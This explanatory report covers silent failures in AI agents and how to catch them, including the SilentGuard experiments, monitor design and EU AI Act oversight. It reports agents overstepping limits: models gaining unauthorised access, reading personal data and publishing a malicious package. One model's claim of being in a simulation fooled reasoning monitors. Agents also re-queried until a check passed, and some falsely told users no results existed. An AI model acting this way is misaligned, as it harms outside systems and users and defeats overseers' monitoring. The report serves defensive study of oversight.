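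In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection the task called for. One agent was asked to fix code that passed outside input to the operating system. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so they passed. In another 52 cases, the agent added a weakness, such as a password written into the program.

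The other 36 cases had a real but inadequate defence. This group had the highest average risk on the researchers' automatic score. These cases may also be the hardest for a human reviewer to catch, because the code visibly includes a security check.

Four of the seven systems divide the work among several agents, and most of their confirmed failures had passed an agent acting as reviewer. The reviewers rarely objected to the security flaw, but the researchers selected cases in which the flaw had survived, so the results don't show how many flaws the reviewers caught. Reviewers probably tend to miss the same flaws as the agents they review, because the systems shared a model and nearly identical instructions. On 26 tasks, which account for 107 of the 170 cases, at least three systems failed with the same type of weakness.

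### Eight weeks with one assistant

Benchmarks end when the agent finishes, so they can't measure how long a failure would have gone unnoticed. In Wu's record of a personal assistant in daily use, the 22 incidents from April to June 2026 went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

People reading the output noticed about 70% of the silent failures, even though the system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks. That share is a rough estimate from one system, whose owner read its output unusually carefully. Because Wu left out any failure that the tests caught straight away, we can't conclude from the record that tests are useless, only that many failures can get past a large set of them.

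Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would stop at least part of the problem from recurring in 13 cases. In most of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure.

Because of a mismatch in field names, 67 of the checks ran no code but reported success for months. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to protect and finding that the check still passed. Anyone who relies on a warning system can test it the same way.

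In four incidents, the assistant or its fallback script turned faulty material into a plausible report. In one, a bad character in a web page caused a request to fail, and the system stored the resulting error messages where it normally kept research notes. A language model asked to find themes in those notes wrote an analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it to its owner as a normal daily digest. The error messages were clear, but they reached the model labelled as research. An explicit error protects against fabrication only if the next program receives it as an error.

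Wu's record, like any collection of known incidents, can't include failures that no one has noticed yet, so the longest delays before detection are probably missing.

### Failures that came to light late

Public incidents have the same bias, and they can't provide a failure rate because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. They do show how people eventually discovered the failures.

*Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See* (Bowling, 2026) retells a CNBC report about a drinks manufacturer whose AI system stopped recognising its products after the company changed the labels for the holidays. The system treated the new packaging as an error and ordered hundreds of thousands of extra cans. In Bowling's account, the company discovered the problem only when the warehouse was full, not through a warning. How long that took isn't clear.

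In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while looking for public statistics. According to Mint, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information, patient-level records or credentials. The company has since isolated similar tests more strictly, restricted their internet access and added monitoring.

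In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security test that should have had no internet connection. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model obtained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information.

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. By 30 July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, but not the January one. An AI agent had carried out the search and missed some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found the January incident in them about seven months after it happened. The company made it public on 9 September,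 as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's files all along, like the 97 e-mails at Knight Capital. The model hadn't hidden what it did. In January it had tried and failed to abandon the task, but that sign of trouble didn't reach anyone who could act on it.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this behaviour reliably. But those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and these monitors treated that claim as true.

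## Warning an agent compared with blocking a failed result

Some of Anthropic's monitors block an action, while others only report it afterwards. Similarly, when a check finds something wrong with a tool's reply, the program that runs an agent's tool calls can be designed to pass the reply to the agent with a warning or to withhold it.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi compared warning an agent with blocking a failed result in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They studied web services that ignore part of a request, and built SilentGuard, a program that catches many such failures by sending the same service extra queries.

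### How a service can ignore part of a request

A web service lets callers filter its records, for example by organism or date. If a request uses a filter name the service doesn't recognise, it can return an error or ignore the filter and answer the rest of the request. If it ignores the filter, the reply carries the usual success code and a plausible number.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found two such failures in a commercial people-search service. They asked it for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and varied only how they wrote the request:

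| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (left out) | 160,884 |

Only the first request was in the form the service expected. The second returned zero, which suggests that there are no such vice presidents. In the third, the service ignored the company size because of the hyphen, so it returned the same count as it would with no size specified. A careful agent might question a zero, but 160,884 looks like a normal result.

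Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three services ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six cut a page of results short without an error when asked for too many records. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults. Only mistaken or excessive requests trigger these faults, so the figure doesn't show how often a correct request fails.

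Agents can guess wrong when the documentation doesn't list the values a tool accepts. Li and colleagues tested agents on a service that filters people by department. It accepted at least 18 department names, but its documentation gave only one example, "executive". Agents looking for information security staff tried "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted name was "it". All 88 attempts with this filter failed. In 94 full conversations that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another value in 11 and never found the right one. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed.

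When the researchers added the accepted names to the tool's machine-readable description, none of 89 attempts failed. Such a list also lets a program reject a wrong value before it reaches the service. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, whose platform connected them to the services, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

An incomplete list of accepted values can cause a different failure. A car-search service listed the options for a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, agents searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. A check on the service can't catch this, because the service correctly answered the request it received.

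### Checking a count against itself

SilentGuard's main check doesn't need to know the right answer. Suppose 100 records meet condition A, of which 30 also meet condition B and 70 don't. The program asks for three counts, which should satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

A working service returns 30, 70 and 100. A service that ignores B returns 100 each time, which must be wrong because the first two numbers should add up to the third. With three conditions, the program repeats the check for each one, which takes up to six extra queries.

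Wrong answers can pass the check if they are consistent with each other. Suppose the service matches the beginning of a word instead of the whole word, and so wrongly counts 10 of the 70 records as meeting B. It returns 40, 60 and 100. The 40 and the 60 are wrong, but they still add up to 100, so the check passes.

The check can also fail when the answer is right. If the service handles B properly but ignores the word "not", it returns 30, 30 and 100. If 10 records have a blank where B should be, a service that works correctly may return 30, 60 and 100. The check is therefore exact, as Dip and colleagues call it, only when the service handles "not" correctly and the field has no missing values. It held on all 25 queries they tried on live services, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

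SilentGuard has two simpler checks for services that this one doesn't suit. It can change a filter's value and test whether the count changes, or compare the filter names in a request with the service's published list and reject any that aren't on it.

### What agents did with a warning

Dip and colleagues invented a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents 36 questions about it, such as how many tumour samples had passed quality control. The catalogue returned only counts, so an agent couldn't inspect the records. The researchers introduced six kinds of persistent fault, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, answered each question twice under each fault.

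| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Right | No count given | Range of wrong answers across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 32–87% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 19–87% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 0–59% |
| Value withheld (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 0–4% |

When there was no fault, the agents got between 83% and 87% of the questions right under all four arrangements.

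The warning alone hardly helped, even though agents often noticed it. With an earlier version of the check, they reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs that produced a warning. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Not all of those answers were silent failures, because a person reading them might see the caveat in time, but a program that extracts only the number would lose it.

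The wording of the task may explain much of this. It told agents to return a count, so an agent that returned a doubtful count was following its instructions. When agents had a check, adding a short line that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without a check, the same line left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the agents had no evidence to act on.

SilentGuard removes the failed number from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. It accepts a final count only if it has passed the check. After rejecting two answers, SilentGuard itself replies that the count can't be determined. The low error rate is therefore partly built into the design, much as a fail-stop computer avoids wrong output by producing none.

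The fall from 70.1% to 1.7% overstates the effect of blocking, because SilentGuard's message also gives the agent permission to abstain. A fairer comparison is with the 18.2% rate for agents that had both a warning and permission. Most of the improvement over a plain warning comes from permission, which requires only one paragraph of instructions. Blocking makes the result much less dependent on the model. A company that relies on permission instead could get a model that is never wrong after a warning or one that is wrong 59% of the time.

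Hiding the failed count also matters. In another version, the program accepted only counts that passed the check but still showed the failed one, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of those errors came from agents that kept sending different queries until one passed, then reported its count.

Blocking is useless if the program can't tell which results to block. The researchers had a language model judge each result, with and without the count check's extra queries, and measured how many answers were wrong:

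| What the judge saw | Agent received its verdict as advice | Program enforced its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The reply and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but also 13.9% of the fault-free ones. When its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

### Stronger models

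Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These are the shares of wrong answers under the same faults:

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without a guard but responded best to warnings. A warning made no clear difference for Luna. Using evidence of a fault is evidently a separate ability from noticing the fault unaided.

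Telling the models to run the count check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5% on average, but it also cut right answers on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models apparently declined to answer too often. When SilentGuard ran the check instead, the models got 98.1% of the fault-free tasks right.

The warnings also reduced accuracy on fault-free tasks to 71.8%. This is odd because the count check raised no false alarms on those tasks when the researchers ran it without a model. Outsiders can't investigate because the team ran the tests on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy prevents it from releasing the logs.

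### What the guard costs

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. From the results for the seven open models, Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the catalogue tasks have a fault, an unguarded agent answers 90% of tasks and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it answers 67% of tasks and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong. Out of 100 tasks, the guard prevents about 20 wrong answers and loses three or four right ones.

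That is a good tradeoff unless wrong answers do almost no harm. The right answers were lost in faulty runs where the count happened to be right, such as when the service ignored "not" and the check raised a false alarm. With the guard, a faulty run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as much text, but it made no extra model calls.

The trade-off is worse for faults the check wasn't designed to catch. After finalising SilentGuard, the researchers wrote six new faults and tested the program on them without an agent. In 216 tasks, wrong answers fell from 132 to 53, but right answers also fell, from 84 to 41. All 53 remaining wrong answers were internally consistent, so they passed the check.

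Another version tried to repair a failed count by calculating it a different way. On the original faults, it got 57.3% of answers right, compared with SilentGuard's 2.4%. On the new faults, it gave 102 wrong answers and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. Users have less reason to question a number marked as verified, so these repairs could do more harm than the original errors.

### When the agent can correct the request

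An agent can recover much more often if the service works and only the request is wrong. Dip and colleagues gave agents questions for nine real services and changed one filter name in the documentation. Without a guard, the seven open models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs and right ones in 3.5%. With SilentGuard, they were wrong in 21.3% and right in 69.5%.

Checking requests against the published filter names accounted for nearly all of the reduction in wrong answers. Used alone, this check left 21.0% of answers wrong. It stopped the bad request, and on services with an ordinary list of filters, the agent could see the permitted names and correct its mistake. Most of the remaining errors came from four services where the filter belongs inside a search phrase, so the agent can't tell from a list of names how to write it. The three GPT-5.6 models did better, with wrong answers falling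 from 57.8% to 8.9%.

The name check did not catch a wrong date format. The wildlife database iNaturalist ignored dates written as day, month and year, and agents following the altered documentation were wrong 97.1% of the time. The check that changes a filter's value reduced this to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right. Agents learned from it that the filter had no effect, but not which format to use. The check also missed some errors because the database grew slightly between the two queries, which made the ignored filter appear to work.

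### When to warn and when to block

SilentGuard blocks a result that fails an exact check but only warns about one that fails a learned check. A learned check is a pattern found in earlier correct replies, such as a price always being positive. An unusual but correct reply can break such a pattern.

SilentGuard estimates the chance of a false alarm as 1/(n + 2) for a pattern that has held in n correct replies, and it blocks a result only if the estimate is 1% or less. This requires at least 98 correct replies without an exception. No learned check in the experiments had more than 52, so all of them produced warnings.

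*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a lightweight monitor, trained only on successful runs, that detects 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. If 20 runs in 1,000 fail, it will flag about 14 of them, along with 49 of the 980 good runs. Blocking every flagged run would therefore stop about 3.5 good runs for each bad one, which is worthwhile only if letting a bad run through does at least 3.5 times as much harm as stopping a good one. Holding a $5,000 payment for an hour easily meets that test, but holding a routine seat change may not.

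The direct evidence for warning instead of blocking is weaker. On 80 multi-tool tasks, agents succeeded 33.5% of the time when learned checks led to warnings and 32.1% when they led to blocking, a difference that could be due to chance.

Since agents often carry on after a warning, an uncertain flag is probably more useful if it triggers a better check. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs a light check on all of its models' traffic and a heavier one only on what the first check flags. This cut the extra computation for the checks from 23% to about 1%. An airline could use a text classifier like Advani's for the first check and then compare the flagged conversations with its payment records, though the second check can't catch errors that the first one misses.

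### What other checks can miss

After the airline's agent issues a refund, a program can check that the refund appears in the database. This would have caught the missing $686. Dip and colleagues list the method but didn't test it. The check shows that a change took effect, not that the change was right. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, that refund will still appear in the database, so the program needs to compare the record with the original request, not with the agent's account of it. The program also needs to allow for delays. If the database takes a minute to update, the refund may not appear at first, and an agent that tries again could pay twice.

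A second check helps only if it uses different information. In the catalogue tests, a reviewer model that examined each call left 73.8% of answers wrong. Sending every query twice and showing both replies left 74.9% wrong, because the service repeated its error. Retrying helps with brief faults. In separate tasks where only the first call to a tool went wrong, agents succeeded 60.4% of the time with automatic retries and 47.6% with SilentGuard. But the retries also repeated bookings, payments or messages more than twice per run on average.

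A bank statement is better evidence of a refund than a second query to the airline's database. It can still arrive too late, and it can't show whether the customer was entitled to the money.

Someone has to check a sample of the actions the warning system didn't flag, because the flags don't show which errors it missed. In the earlier refund example, 886 actions a week had no flag and 4 of them were wrong. An auditor would need to check more than half of the 886 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error that week. About 65 random checks a week would give the same chance of finding at least one error over ten weeks.

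Srikumar and Nguyen recommend learning from network security, where systems may record one in every 1,000 packets of data. At that rate, the auditor would check fewer than one unflagged refund a week. Networks carry so many packets that this sample still shows general patterns, but an airline looking for rare mistakes needs to check a much larger share of its refunds.

**Handing over to a person.** People can recognise problems that nobody programmed a check for, but they need time and the right information. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals. It also warns that an agent can wait indefinitely if its reviewer is away and approvals have no time limit.

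A reviewer can also accept the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent that misread the Berlin customer's booking time asks an employee to approve a €200 fee "because the customer cancelled after 25 hours". The employee will probably approve it. Showing the original booking time and its time zone would give the employee a chance to notice the error.

Limits on what an agent may do help even when every check fails. If the agent can issue at most $500 a day in refunds without approval, a week of unnoticed errors can cost no more than $3,500 in refunds. That limit covers only refunds, so the agent could still cancel the wrong flights. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that such limits require someone to predict what could go wrong, which is why they also want monitoring.

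### Matching the check to the action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person while the agent is still working. It proposes that the need for this monitoring depends on the stakes, how easily someone can reverse the action, and how much freedom the agent has. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

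The airline might apply the first two factors like this:

| Action | Stakes | Can the airline reverse it? | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a fare rule for staff | Usually low | Yes, before anyone relies on it | Sample some summaries |
| Change a seat | Low | Until someone else takes the old seat | Read the booking back |
| Refund $40 | Low | Perhaps, but it may not be worth the effort | Read the payment back and sample |
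| Refund $5,000 | High | Often not after the money leaves | Compare with the original payment and get approval first |
| Delete a customer's records | High | Only from a working backup | Test the backup and get approval first |

Partnership on AI lists sending messages as irreversible, along with moving money and deleting data. That is technically right, but stakes have to be considered along with reversibility, so a routine gate reminder doesn't need the same approval as a letter admitting legal liability.

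Whether an action can be reversed also depends on when someone discovers the error. The airline can undo a mistaken seat change today, but perhaps not after another passenger has taken the seat. The reversibility of a silent failure should therefore be judged at the time somebody is likely to discover it. This is a reason to check more for errors that nobody will complain about, such as a refund that is too large, even if the airline could easily correct them today.

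Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents themselves, and that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people or miss serious failures. It recommends checks before an action, during it and across the whole task.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require some of this oversight for high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, credit and policing. An airline's refund agent would probably not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products in Annex I. Amendments published in July postponed the Annex III duties, which would have started on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act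 Update* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
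- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

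Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a system must flag or a maximum delay before it warns someone. Aviation sets such limits for satellite navigation, but they would be hard to write for systems as varied as exam graders and credit scorers. A provider will have to decide how much error detection effective oversight requires, and a regulator may disagree.

Reminding people about over-reliance is also a weak safeguard if they can't see the error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the duty to give such reminders and describes an uneven division of responsibility between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. A provider can explain the risk in training material, but the company using the system decides how many cases each employee must review in an hour.

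The duty to allow a stop in a safe state requires more than a stop button. A working button would have helped Summer Yue, who couldn't stop her email agent from her phone. But if an agent is moving a passenger to another flight, and an employee presses stop after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, the passenger has no ticket. A safe stop would restore the old booking or finish buying the new one before the agent halts.
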